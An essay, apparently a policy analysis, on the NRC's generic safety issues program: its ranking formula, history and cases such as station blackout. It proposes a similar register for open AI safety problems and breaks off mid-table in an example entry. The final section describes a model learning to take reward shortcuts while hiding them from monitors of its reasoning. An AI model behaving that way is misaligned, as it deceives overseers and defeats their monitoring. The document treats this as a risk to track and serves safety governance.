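# The NRC generic safety issues program as an analogy for open AI safety problems

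## How the NRC tracked safety questions it could not yet answer

The generic issues program of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a public system for handling safety questions that apply to many nuclear reactors and that nobody could answer when someone first raised them. The NRC, which has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975, numbers each question, judges its importance, assigns people to it and publishes the outcome. Most of the reactors keep running in the meantime. AI regulators face a roughly similar situation because companies deploy AI systems with unsolved safety problems, and the NRC's records cover almost fifty years of one agency's attempts to manage such a situation.

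### Running reactors with open questions

An inspector who finds a cracked pipe at one plant can make the owner replace it. A safety concern about a whole class of plants is harder to deal with, because engineers may not yet know whether it is justified, and shutting down every plant in the class while they find out is expensive.

In October 1972, an anonymous writer sent the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel that reviews license applications, a list of 13 supposedly unresolved safety matters at the Kewaunee and Prairie Island projects. One was that a steam pipe could burst outside the containment building and the steam could disable equipment that operators need to shut the reactor down. Other plants had steam pipes too, and according to Gossick's *Proposed Reply to Messers Nader and Abbotts* (1978), the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor,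 asked every utility with an operating plant or a pending operating license to study the danger at its own site. Where modifications would take a long time, the staff required extra pipe inspections in the meantime.

The NRC let plants run in such cases because of a design philosophy called defense in depth. The NRC (1978) told Congress that designers assume people will err and materials will fail, so they put several lines of defense between a fault and the public. Doubt about one line therefore does not mean that the plant is unsafe. When a new concern came up, the staff first asked whether it called for immediate action. Occasionally it did. In 1975, boiling water reactors had to run at reduced power because of wear in the channel boxes around their fuel. Sometimes a change in operating procedures gave the staff more time. In most cases the staff decided that no immediate step was necessary.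 A question entered the program only after the staff had judged that the affected plants could go on operating.

In June 1978 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a colleague, John Abbotts, asked the NRC not to license any plant until it had resolved every significant generic issue relevant to that plant. Lee Gossick, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave the commissioners a draft refusal. His staff argued that the regulations already required large safety margins in every design, and that the list of generic issues made safety problems look worse than they were. Of the 130 tasks in the top three categories, only about 40 were meant to determine whether safety requirements should be stricter, and not all of those applied to each type of reactor.

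Gossick's staff conceded that the Commission relied on staff judgment to decide when safety margins had shrunk too far, and that the written criteria the Commission had requested for this judgment were not yet available. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report from a watchdog group, quotes an NRC spokesperson who in 1984 called generic safety issues "an accommodation to the nuclear power industry", a way to license plants without settling significant questions. A single remark, repeated by a hostile group twelve years later, is weak evidence of motive, but its description of the effect is close to what the NRC itself had told Congress.

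### From a directive to a catalogue

On October 8, 1976 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to draw up a plan for resolving generic issues, with schedules, priorities and staffing needs. A task force began designing the program in February 1977, and the reactor licensing office started using it that April. Congress made the program a legal duty in December 1977, when it added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that had created the NRC. The section required the Commission to plan for the "specification and analysis of unresolved safety issues", take whatever corrective measures proved necessary, submit the plan by January 1, 1978 and report progress every year. The legislators who settled the final text also wanted timetables, cost estimates, the priority of each issue and the basis for it.

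In January 1978 the NRC published NUREG-0410, a technical report on its unresolved safety questions. The staff had reviewed hundreds of suggestions, including 27 problems that members of the licensing office thought the agency was handling unsatisfactorily. The office's divisions proposed more than 350 tasks for Categories A and B, the top two of four categories. A steering committee merged duplicates and removed questions that needed a policy decision rather than a technical answer. That left 133 tasks, with 41 in Category A, 72 in B, 17 in C and 3 in D. Each Category A task got a manager and a detailed action plan, and its schedule could not slip without the explicit approval of the committee's chairman. The NRC committed to publishing the issues, their categories, the approved plans and eventually the results.

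All of this was in place before March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident added many new issues and led the staff to replace their ranking method. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* describes how often that method had already changed. The staff sorted issues into four classes of importance in 1977 and eight groups by type in early 1978, first used risk assessment later that year, and in early 1979 used a points system that counted deadline pressure as well as safety. After the accident they concluded that the points were too subjective. Item IV.E.2 of the TMI Action Plan, the NRC's list of post-accident work, called for a plan for the early resolution of safety issues. To carry this out, the staff devised a numerical ranking that compared the risk a fix might remove with its cost, and the commissioners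 approved it in December 1983. The rankings and outcomes went into NUREG-0933, a catalogue created after the accident that includes many issues from before it.

The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, as the catalogue is now titled, has seven groups:

- TMI Action Plan items, from the Three Mile Island accident
- Task Action Plan items, mostly from the 1978 program
- new generic issues, from various sources
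- human factors issues
- Chernobyl issues
- nuclear material safety and safeguards issues
- Fukushima issues

The entries vary widely. The contents pages open with the NRC's *TMI Action Plan Items*, and the topics listed include station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power), blue mussels blocking the flow of service water, and the value of aerial photographs for evaluating sites.

The NRC uses "generic safety issue" (GSI) for a concern about the design, construction or operation of nuclear plants that could apply to all plants, several plants or one class of them, and that could lead to safety improvements and to new or changed requirements or guidance. Since 1999 the agency has mostly used the term "generic issue" instead. An unresolved safety issue (USI) is more serious. It affects a number of plants, poses important questions about whether existing safety requirements are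 adequate, has no final resolution yet, and involves conditions "not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants affected". The last condition matters most, because it means that a plant may run with a USI temporarily but not indefinitely. USIs have included station blackout and the possibility that a reactor would fail to shut itself down after a disturbance. The Commission has designated no new USI since December 1981, according to the NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015), the directive that sets out the program's current procedure.

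### An issue's way through the six steps

From 1983 to 1999 the procedure had six steps: identification, prioritization, resolution, imposition, implementation and verification. NRC staff, the ACRS or outsiders could start the process by raising a concern. The staff gave separate labels to questions about environmental impact or licensing procedure, and to proposals to relax requirements that cost plant owners money but had little effect on public risk. They classified the remaining concerns as safety issues, which moved on to prioritization.

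To prioritize an issue, a branch of the NRC estimated the risk and the cost, often using figures from a contractor, Battelle's Pacific Northwest Laboratories. Other NRC units with relevant expertise reviewed the analysis. The director of the responsible office then approved a rank of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or DROP, which completed the prioritization. Once an issue was ranked LOW or DROP, the NRC stopped pursuing it, although the staff periodically reviewed the LOW issues in case new information had turned up. Industry and the public could comment after the ranking was published, and their comments could prompt a reassessment.

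The staff did not rank issues that seemed serious enough to need immediate action, because those decisions could not wait for the analysis. The NRC generally handled such issues by asking the affected owners, in a bulletin, to respond to a specific problem, or by issuing a binding order. The catalogue therefore mostly records hazards that the NRC thought could wait. Even a HIGH rank generally meant that a concern was not severe enough for a prompt shutdown.

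HIGH and MEDIUM issues moved on to resolution. The staff planned the work and drew on operating experience, tests and probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate accident risk from the failure rates of parts and people. They used the findings to write a proposal, with a cost-benefit analysis of each practical alternative. The proposal then went to an internal committee on generic requirements and, as appropriate, to the ACRS, the executive director and the commissioners. The NRC also sought public comment on changes to rules and regulatory guides. According to the NRC, resolution usually took several months to a few years, though some issues stayed open for decades.

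In the imposition step, responsibility passed to the licensees, the companies that hold the operating licenses. For existing plants, this step ended when every affected licensee had committed to specific actions and a schedule. The NRC did not normally review planned modifications beforehand, which made it easier for licensees to finish within two refueling outages. They had at most three years from the release of the new requirement or guidance. In the implementation step, licensees carried out the work on equipment, structures, procedures or operating instructions. Each licensee had 30 days after finishing to certify the work in writing, and the step ended when the last certification arrived.

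Even with a certificate in place, NRC inspectors could still find during verification that a plant needed more work. Under the procedure in force from 1999, the NRC verified changes through audits and inspections, though it did not necessarily check every modification. Verification ended for each plant once the final inspection report was out and the responsible NRC office had judged the changes adequate.

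About 836 issues went through this procedure between 1983 and 1999. Not all of them were serious dangers, as the example of the aerial photographs suggests.

### What "resolved" meant

The NRC counted an issue as resolved at the end of the third of six steps, once it had either established a new requirement or new guidance, or made a documented, authoritative decision that no change in requirements was warranted. An issue could therefore be resolved without any plant having changed anything.

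The NRC (2018) estimates that since 1983 more than 60 percent of the issues that passed screening have produced new or revised "regulatory products", a broad term that includes staff reports and policy papers as well as rules. Of these issues, 46 percent led directly to a product, 18 percent did so indirectly and 36 percent led to none. Policies and rules account for only 14 percent of the total, but some of the results were substantial. Work on station blackout led to a federal rule, and concern that debris from a burst coolant pipe could clog the strainers on emergency pumps led plants to install larger strainers.

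The NRC could consider an issue resolved while research on it continued. By 1978 its staff considered the steam pipe question resolved because review standards had been in place since 1975 and the review of operating plants was complete except for some final work on one. Nader and Abbotts pointed to the studies still under way. Gossick's staff replied that a regulator must keep checking its requirements after resolving an issue, and that they expected any changes resulting from further research to relax the rules.

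The backfit test determined whether a resolution applied to existing plants. A backfit is a new requirement on a plant that is already licensed. The staff first asked whether the change was necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety. If it was, the NRC imposed it regardless of cost. If the change would only improve safety beyond that level, the staff had to analyze it under the nine factors in the NRC's backfit rule, which include the cost of installing and maintaining it.

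The NRC gives new designs less latitude. An applicant who wants the NRC to certify a reactor design must propose technical resolutions for all the relevant USIs and medium- and high-priority GSIs in the catalogue. This requirement is probably the catalogue's most direct legal effect, and it applies at the design stage, when changes are cheapest, rather than in an operating plant, where the same fix can be extremely expensive.

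### The redesigns, and the program in 2026

In 1999 the NRC replaced the four ranks with a screening process, part of a new eight-stage procedure. A review panel considered whether a proposed issue might bear on adequate protection, offer a substantial safety enhancement or reduce an unnecessary regulatory burden. Issues that met none of these criteria went no further, and the agency then treated every issue that passed screening as highly significant. A 1995 law that cut back federal reporting ended the requirement for an annual NRC report to Congress in December 1999, and the 1999 edition was the last to cover the unresolved issues. Congress now gets the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which has a short section on the program.

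In 2007 the NRC overhauled the program, putting its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research in overall charge and narrowing the program's task to finding a regulatory remedy, which other offices would then carry out. The agency also confirmed that questions needing long-term research did not belong in the program.

The 2015 directive cut the process from five stages to three and set a target for each: 9 to 18 months for screening, one to three years for assessment, and five to ten years for implementation by the responsible regulatory office. An issue that meets every target therefore takes about 7 to 14.5 years. The staff must also supply a "justification for ongoing operation", a finding that the risk is acceptable without any remedial action while the work goes on, and must check it again whenever the issue advances. The judgment itself dates from 1978, when it was made as an issue entered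 the program, and the directive added the duty to revisit it.

In 2026 the NRC's list of active generic issues is empty. Its web page *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation*, last updated on August 27, shows none in the third stage, and the agency also reported none for April to September 2025. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored* (Lochbaum, 2018) noted that the agency's public dashboard showed three open issues in March 2018, including the risk that upstream dams might fail and flood nuclear sites. American reactors can still have open safety questions when the list is empty, because under the 2015 rules a proposal becomes a generic issue only when the research office hands it over for implementation, and the program does not accept questions that another NRC process is already handling.

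Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, Power Magazine reported. So far the order seems to have changed the rest of the NRC more than the generic issues program. The reorganization plan on the NRC's *Changes Ahead* page (April 2026) keeps the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research and adds technical training to its duties, but does not mention generic issues. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) gives examples of what the NRC has overhauled under the order, including reactor oversight and the channel for staff dissent, but not the generic issues program.

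A licensing package that the NRC proposed on July 1, 2026 could matter more. It would amend Parts 50 and 52 of the federal nuclear regulations, which contain the backfit rule and the duty on new designs, so the executive order may still affect how binding the program's findings are. Section 210 is a statute, however, so an executive order cannot repeal it.

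## How the NRC ranked issues by risk and cost

Under the points system of early 1979, NRC staff scored every issue on five criteria: safety significance, environmental significance, licensing effectiveness, deadline pressure, and whether a fix meant altering existing plants or only changing future ones. The NRC still regards that system as a major improvement on what came before. But the criteria had no common unit, so someone had to decide how much deadline pressure was worth how much safety, and an issue could rank high for reasons that had little to do with danger. Such judgments help explain why the staff found the points too subjective after the Three Mile Island accident.

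### The ratio and its inputs

The method approved in December 1983 set the cost of a fix against the risk it would remove, in one ratio:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- C is the total cost, in dollars, of developing the fix and installing it at every affected plant.
- N is the number of reactors involved.
- F is the reduction in accident frequency, in accidents per reactor per year.
- T is the average remaining life of the affected plants, in years.
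- D is the public dose from one accident, in person-rem.

A person-rem is a unit of total radiation dose to a population, the average dose in rem times the number of people exposed. The denominator is the total dose that the fix should prevent over the remaining life of the plants, so R is the cost of preventing one person-rem, and a low R means the fix is good value. The formula appears as a fraction in the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993), an earlier edition of the catalogue, but the fraction bar is missing from the current web page. *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1984) uses the inverse ratio, in "man-rem" per million dollars, so a high score is better in that edition.

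To estimate F, analysts identified the specific events behind a concern and traced how those events could lead to an accident, using fault trees or event diagrams where possible. They preferred figures from operating experience, then from earlier risk studies. Where neither existed, they used engineering judgment and stated the basis for it.

The dose, D, came from a standard table of 14 types of radioactive release, with doses from 20 to 7.1 million person-rem. The table assumed 340 people per square mile within 50 miles of the plant, weather from Moline, Illinois, and no evacuation. Because the table described a typical site, the results could be used to compare issues but not to measure the danger at any particular plant.

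To estimate the cost, C, the staff priced both NRC and industry labor at $100,000 per person-year and each day of plant shutdown at $300,000, in 1982 dollars. If a fix would also make an accident less likely, they could subtract the owner's expected saving from the cost. In the 1993 edition, they valued the complete loss of a plant at about $2 billion.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Generic Items* (1982) reports that several members thought the cost figures were too low, both for a day's shutdown and for replacing a plant, which the staff then assumed would cost $1 billion. If they were right, the two errors worked in opposite directions. Underestimating the cost of a shutdown makes fixes look cheap and can raise their rank, while too low a replacement cost shrinks the saving from preventing the loss of a plant and so makes fixes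 look expensive. One member, David Okrent, objected more fundamentally that the psychological impact of an accident would be so large that radiation dose might be a poor measure of its importance.

### Four ranks and a chart

An issue's rank determined how much work it got. HIGH called for strong efforts to resolve the issue as early as practical. The staff periodically reviewed open HIGH issues to see whether any should become USIs. They did not rank existing USIs, which already had high priority. MEDIUM meant that a worthwhile improvement seemed possible. The staff would plan the work over the following years, without interfering with HIGH issues. LOW meant little or no prospect of an improvement that was both substantial and worthwhile. DROP was for proposals that had no merit, had negligible significance or duplicated another issue.

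In the 1984 edition, a LOW rank generally meant that the available information did not show whether an issue was worth pursuing, and that more information might move it to MEDIUM or DROP. By 1993, a LOW rank ended work on the issue. Practice may have changed less than the written definition, since the staff had told the advisory committee in 1982 that they wanted to do no further work on LOW issues.

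To assign a rank, the staff first looked at how far a fix would reduce core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. At the extremes this settled the matter. In between, the rank also depended on whether R was below a cutoff, which the Commission raised from $1,000 to $2,000 per person-rem on September 18, 1995. With the later cutoff, the chart looks like this:

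| Reduction in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10⁻⁴ | HIGH | HIGH |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | LOW | DROP |
| Less than 10⁻⁷ | DROP | DROP |

A reduction of 10⁻⁴ means one fewer core damage accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation. Above that level, a high cost did not lower an issue's rank, because the NRC held that a very important problem deserves attention even if nobody has found an affordable fix. Below 10⁻⁷, the NRC considered an issue not worth the staff's attention even if the fix cost almost nothing.

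The staff used extra scales based on radiation dose when core damage frequency did not fully measure an issue's risk. A weakness in the containment building, for example, may leave the chance of core damage unchanged but make an accident much worse for the public. When an issue affected more than 30 plants, the staff also considered its total effect on all of them.

### An invented example

Suppose that an issue affects 20 reactors with an average of 25 years left to run. A fix would prevent 5 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents per reactor per year, and each accident would expose the public to 1,000,000 person-rem. All of these numbers are made up. The dose averted is

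20 × (5 × 10⁻⁶) × 25 × 1,000,000 = 2,500 person-rem.

If the fix costs $4 million, R is $1,600 per person-rem. The issue ranks MEDIUM and goes on to resolution because the frequency reduction lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and R is below $2,000. If the fix costs $10 million, R is $4,000, so the issue ranks LOW and the NRC stops pursuing it, even though the danger is the same. Under the $1,000 cutoff that applied until September 1995, the issue would have ranked LOW even with the $4 million fix.

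The rank also affects new designs, because applicants for design certification do not have to address LOW issues. An early guess about the cost of retrofitting old plants can therefore decide whether the designer of a new plant has to address an issue. For this purpose, the NRC treats any issue that passes the post-1999 screening and assessment as HIGH.

R also depends on the assumed lifetime, T. For issues ranked after March 31, 1994, the staff had to consider a possible 20-year license renewal. In the example, increasing T from 25 to 45 years lowers R for the $10 million fix to about $2,200, just above the cutoff.

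### The older thresholds

The chart above dates from 1993, apart from the later cost cutoff. Before that the staff used lower risk thresholds, which the catalogue preserves in an appendix, the NRC's *Priority Ranking Numerical Thresholds Used in Prioritizations Completed Before June 30, 1993*. An issue was then always HIGH if it exceeded any one of these:

- 1,000 person-rem per reactor over its remaining life
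- 50,000 person-rem for all affected reactors together
- 10⁻⁵ large-scale core melts per reactor-year
- 5 × 10⁻⁴ core melts per year for all affected reactors together

The first figure is from the 1984 edition. The web pages now give it as 11,000, apparently a misprint. They also set the DROP threshold at 1 percent of the HIGH thresholds, rather than the 1984 edition's 0.1 percent.

Under the older rules, an issue that reached a tenth of a HIGH threshold ranked at least MEDIUM, no matter how much the fix cost. The invented issue reached half the HIGH threshold for core melt, so it would have ranked MEDIUM with either fix. After 1993, it would have ranked LOW with the $10 million fix.

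The staff raised the thresholds because so much of their work had produced no new regulation. According to the NRC, only 3 of the 27 MEDIUM issues it had resolved, and about half of the HIGH ones, had led to regulatory action. For example, the NRC ranked an item on operating procedures from the TMI Action Plan HIGH because a fix might spare the public 105,000 person-rem, even though the item's score and its effect on core melt frequency pointed to MEDIUM. The NRC later closed it with no new requirements. The work still had some benefit, since plant owners had in many cases made voluntary improvements while an issue was open, though for MEDIUM issues the gains were usually marginal.

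In *Revised Guidelines for Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1992), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the proposed changes, including a tenfold increase in the risk thresholds, "mostly arbitrary". The committee accepted that a larger share of the remaining issues would lead to action, but expected the NRC to discard more issues that full analysis would have shown to be significant. It recommended plotting the issues that had already led to action, apparently 16, and drawing the boundaries to include them all. The Commission approved the revision in July 1993 and kept the tenfold increase in the core damage threshold.

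The committee seems to have had the stronger argument. The staff could count the issues they had studied unnecessarily, but not the ones they had wrongly set aside, because those never got a full analysis. An agency that adjusts its thresholds by counting only the unnecessary studies will tend to set them too high.

### Where judgment came in

The staff treated the chart's rank as tentative and then adjusted it. When doubt was large or the evidence conflicted, their rule was to assign the highest rank reasonably consistent with the nature of the issue. An issue could rank HIGH simply because its risk was unusually uncertain and a pessimistic estimate would show an important safety concern. The staff also generally chose fairly cautious risk figures when the range was wide. They set the bands far apart, with a factor of 100 between a HIGH level of risk and a LOW one, partly because they knew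 their estimates were poor.

Uncertainty also causes a mathematical problem. Suppose that the $4 million fix in the example might avert either 100 or 4,900 person-rem, with equal probability. The average is still 2,500, and dividing the cost by that average gives $1,600 as before. But the two possible values of R are $40,000 and about $816, which average about $20,400. The first calculation points to MEDIUM and the second to LOW. The NRC warned its analysts that the first is a poor estimate of the second when the risk reduction is very uncertain, and that they should use the average ratio with caution.

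Poorly understood problems were even harder to rank, because the staff could not calculate C without assuming some fix. Under the guidance, the staff were to take account of ill-defined problems and those without an evident solution, so that these got at least the resources needed to understand them. If an issue had no evident solution, the staff could rank it on safety significance alone, hoping to prompt a search for an affordable fix. It is less clear how readily the program accepted such problems. In 1982 Warren Minners, who presented the method for the staff, told the advisory committee that a generic issue by definition did not need research, and that anything that did was a research project. Chester Siess, a committee member, rejected the distinction and pointed to a long-term earthquake program on the NRC's own list that had needed research from the start.

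Other considerations could also change the rank that the formula produced, including the loss of one of a plant's layers of defense, the likelihood that a fix would become much more expensive during a delay, and "acute knowledgeable professional controversy" about an issue's importance or how to handle it. The 1984 list of considerations also included concern among the public, the commissioners or Congress, but the 1993 list did not.

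Another weakness was that the staff assessed each issue separately, although one fix might prevent some of the same accidents as another. For human factors issues, the estimated reductions in core melt frequency could add up to twice the entire contribution of human factors to risk. *Management Weaknesses Affect Nuclear Regulatory Commission Efforts To Address Safety Issues* (1984), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, recommended that the NRC analyze overlapping issues to define their priority better, and that it make the rankings more reliable as risk assessment improved. The NRC replied to the second point that it was already using better data and methods as they became available. The GAO did find that the NRC had improved its methods for judging how much issues mattered to safety.

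### The NRC's own verdict on the method

The NRC described its criteria and estimates as "neither rigorous nor precise". It said the staff used a good deal of professional judgment, "often tenuously based", both in choosing numbers for the formula and in adjusting the result. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had reached a similar view before the method was approved. Its *ACRS Report on the Proposed Generic Safety Issues Prioritization Methodology* (1983) called the method logical but the uncertainties very large, and the committee expected that considerations outside the formula might greatly influence many final ranks.

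The NRC defended the process on the grounds that it was systematic, used numbers as far as was reasonable, and left a "visible" record of the reasons for each rank. It added that imprecision did limited harm because the staff needed only four broad categories. This last argument is weak for issues near a boundary between categories, where a modest error in the cost estimate could decide whether anyone worked on an issue at all.

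The argument from visibility is stronger. In 1982 the staff proposed to drop the issue of turbine missiles, fragments that a turbine can throw off if it breaks apart. Okrent asked why the staff had been asking applicants to reorient their turbines if the issue was unimportant. Minners could offer no technical basis beyond the published draft, and he conceded that for lack of time the staff had also relied on judgment instead of analysis for some other issues. The written ranking gave Okrent a specific claim to challenge, though it did not make the decision sound.

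## The case for a similar register of open AI safety problems

No published author appears to have proposed the generic issues program as a model for AI regulation, so the case for an AI version has to be inferred from the NRC's own record. An AI version would be a public register in which a regulator gives each open safety problem an owner, a rank and a status. Several authors have borrowed other parts of nuclear regulation, and some of their proposals are close to such a register.

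### What AI researchers have borrowed so far

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) point out in *When Code Isn't Law* that no regulator can directly check a deep learning system against a written rule, because its behavior emerges from training rather than from a specified design. They still think the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power are worth adapting for AI. They argue that policymakers should contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe designs. Their proposed tools include a consolidated authority, licenses, mandatory disclosures about training data and models, formal verification of system behavior, and the capacity to intervene quickly.

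The NRC's approach to its open issues was roughly to contain the risk while funding research on it. A register of open AI safety problems would link restrictions on models to the research. Without one, a regulator could restrict models and fund research for years without anyone having to say which results would justify lifting or tightening which restrictions.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many concern the early atomic age, deterrence or international institutions, but a fairly new group deals with domestic safety regulation. The works in this group recommend risk thresholds set in advance, a single oversight body with a clear mandate, liability rules like those for nuclear operators, and incident reporting. Hatz describes the group as quite optimistic that AI regulators can build on proven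 frameworks.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software, changes quickly and has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that the analogy can supply concepts and warnings about failed approaches, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two fields are not closely alike. This defense gives a register only limited support, because copying a procedure is a direct transfer of policy, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires much closer similarity. Supporters of a register therefore have to show that regulators can describe, assign and close AI problems roughly as the NRC did with reactor problems.

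*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes something closer to how the NRC program works. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those that had reported nothing. Ortega bases this partly on the NRC's incident rules. But the process begins only after an incident, whereas a register can also include questions about failures that nobody has seen yet. The two would work well together, since a string of similar incidents is a good reason to add an entry to the register.

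Whether the NRC is a good agency to imitate is a separate question. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched all US federal agencies for case studies relevant to advanced AI. The NRC ranked at the 98th percentile overall, for risk assessment and for attention to uncertainty, but only at the 48th for enforcement against powerful companies. The paper presents the scores as suggestions for further study, not endorsements, and the measures are crude. The uncertainty score is based on how often relevant terms appear in federal regulations, but the NRC set out the generic issues program mostly in reports and internal directives, so the score is little guide to the program. The enforcement score is based on fines against companies now in the S&P 500. Still, the middling enforcement score is a reason to ask how often the program led to anything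 binding.

### Acting before the answer is known

When the NRC did not understand a danger, it wrote the gap down, assigned people to work on it and asked for a reason why plants could run in the meantime. A regulator could instead approve nothing until researchers have the answer, but that is extremely expensive if they need ten years. It could also regulate only what it understands, but then the least understood dangers get the least attention.

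That last demand had some legal force from early on. In the River Bend case of 1977, the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board held that the staff's safety evaluation of a plant should explain how each significant unresolved generic question bore on that plant. The staff might show that the problem was already solved for that reactor, that a solution was likely before it started up, or that the problem would not matter for several years and other protection would be available if it was still open by then. In the North Anna case of 1978, the board extended this reasoning to operating licenses, so the staff had to explain why a plant could run safely before a general solution existed.

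An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer whether it has already dealt with the problem in this model, or whether a fix will be ready before release. If the developer says the problem matters only at a level of capability the model has not reached, the regulator could ask what it will do if a later model reaches that level before a fix is ready.

Station blackout, issue A-44, was an open question that led to a binding rule. Many of the systems that remove heat from the core depend on alternating current, so a blackout can disable them. The NRC's *Item A-44* traces the concern to operating experience. Plants had reported numerous failures of emergency diesel generators to start or run, and several plants had lost all outside power. In a few cases a plant lost all alternating current, though power returned quickly and without serious consequences. A 1975 federal risk study had also found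 that a blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of the two plants it covered. The NRC made the question a USI in 1979 (one of its later reports gives 1980) and closed it with a new rule in June 1988.

The rule (eCFR, *Loss of all alternating current power*) requires every light-water plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compares the rule's expected and actual results. All plants wrote procedures for coping with a blackout, trained staff to use them, made modifications where necessary and ensured that they could cope for four or eight hours. Some added diesel or gas turbine generators. Before the rule, only 11 of 78 plants surveyed had a formal program to keep their emergency diesels reliable, and afterwards all plants had one. The estimated frequency of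 core damage from blackouts fell by about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, slightly more than the 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ the NRC had expected.

The NRC's cost estimate was much worse, too low by a factor of four. Three-quarters of the industry's cost came from extra power supplies that the agency had not expected owners to buy. Owners seem to have bought them partly for other benefits, such as longer permitted outages for their existing diesel generators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* attributes the long wait for the rule to strenuous industry objections.

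Issue A-9 is probably a better parallel for AI, because it depended on a number that nobody could measure well. It concerned anticipated transients without scram, in which a disturbance that designers expect from time to time is followed by a failure of the automatic shutdown system. The NRC's *Item A-9* begins with a 1973 technical report. The staff then discussed the problem with reactor vendors for several years and declared it a USI in January 1979. In 1980, the staff proposed a phased solution in the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors*, with some improvements to equipment and procedures within one or two years. The final rule came in June 1984.

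The requirements, as set out in the eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, depend on the type of reactor:

- Every pressurized water reactor needs equipment, independent of the normal shutdown system, that starts the backup feedwater supply and trips the turbine.
- Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox also need a second shutdown system of a different kind.
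- Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the control rods, a system that can inject a boron solution to stop the reaction, and automatic tripping of the recirculation pumps.

While the NRC was drafting this rule, there was considerable disagreement about how reliable the existing shutdown systems were. They probably failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so operating experience could not settle the argument. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) identifies this uncertainty as a major reason for adopting the rule. An independent backup is valuable whichever side is right about the main system. Waiting for a firm number would have delayed the rule past 2001, when the staff finished their review and their estimates of the failure probability still ran from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, a range of about thirtyfold.

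The review found that all four groups of reactors had met the staff's goal of at most 10⁻⁵ such events per reactor-year, although a few individual plants had somewhat higher risk. The new equipment was only partly responsible. Automatic shutdowns also fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 on, which gave the shutdown systems far fewer chances to fail. The Commission had recommended that reduction but had not required it. The staff also reported a problem that nobody had considered when drafting the rule. Keeping fuel in the reactor longer had distorted some fuel assemblies, and control rods had gone in slowly or incompletely. An AI regulator should expect similar surprises when developers change how they train models, and should be ready to reopen closed entries.

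A-44 and A-9 are favorable cases. Few of the issues that passed screening led to policies or rules, the NRC was reviewing its own work, and the risk reductions were calculated, not observed in accident records. The two issues are therefore good evidence that a register can lead to binding improvements under deep uncertainty, but weak evidence that it usually will. The lesson from A-9 also depends on having safeguards that fail independently. For an AI model, one such safeguard might be a monitor built on a different principle from the model's own training, but it is unclear how independent that monitor would be.

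### Making new designs answer the list

Federal regulations require applicants to propose resolutions for the catalogue's relevant issues in new designs (10 CFR 52.47(a)(21)). Section 52.79(a)(20) requires the same of applicants for a combined license, which covers both building and running a plant. Applicants use the version of the catalogue that was current up to six months before the NRC dockets the application, so they don't have to revise a finished design because of a late addition. The NRC publishes a table of the issues that applicants must consider, which includes station blackout and A-9 as well as narrower issues such as the effect of extreme cold on instruments.

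Under this arrangement, the regulator can demand a solution to a problem without knowing one itself. The applicant must propose a solution, and the staff must judge whether it is good enough. Applicants also have a reason to help close an issue, because an open issue makes every application harder.

The AI equivalent would require the developer of a new frontier model to propose a resolution for each relevant entry in the register before release. AI developers release new models far more often than anyone designs a reactor, so the requirement would take effect sooner and apply more often than in the nuclear industry. But it would work only where a developer needs permission to release a model, which is one reason the licensing regime that Judge and colleagues recommend matters. Its strictness would also depend on the reviewers, since an agency without enough expertise might accept a vague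 plan.

### An illustrative entry

A hypothetical case shows what an entry could contain. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behavior, such as taking a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task as intended. If a developer, perhaps by accident, penalizes a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts. But it might instead learn to take them without mentioning them. Its reasoning would then look cleaner but be less useful as a warning.

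The problem is generic in the NRC's sense, since any developer that trains models to write out their reasoning could make the same mistake. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them. People and programs that monitor the reasoning would then miss the shortcuts. |
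| Systems affected | All models that write out their reasoning, where the developer relies on that reasoning for monitoring |
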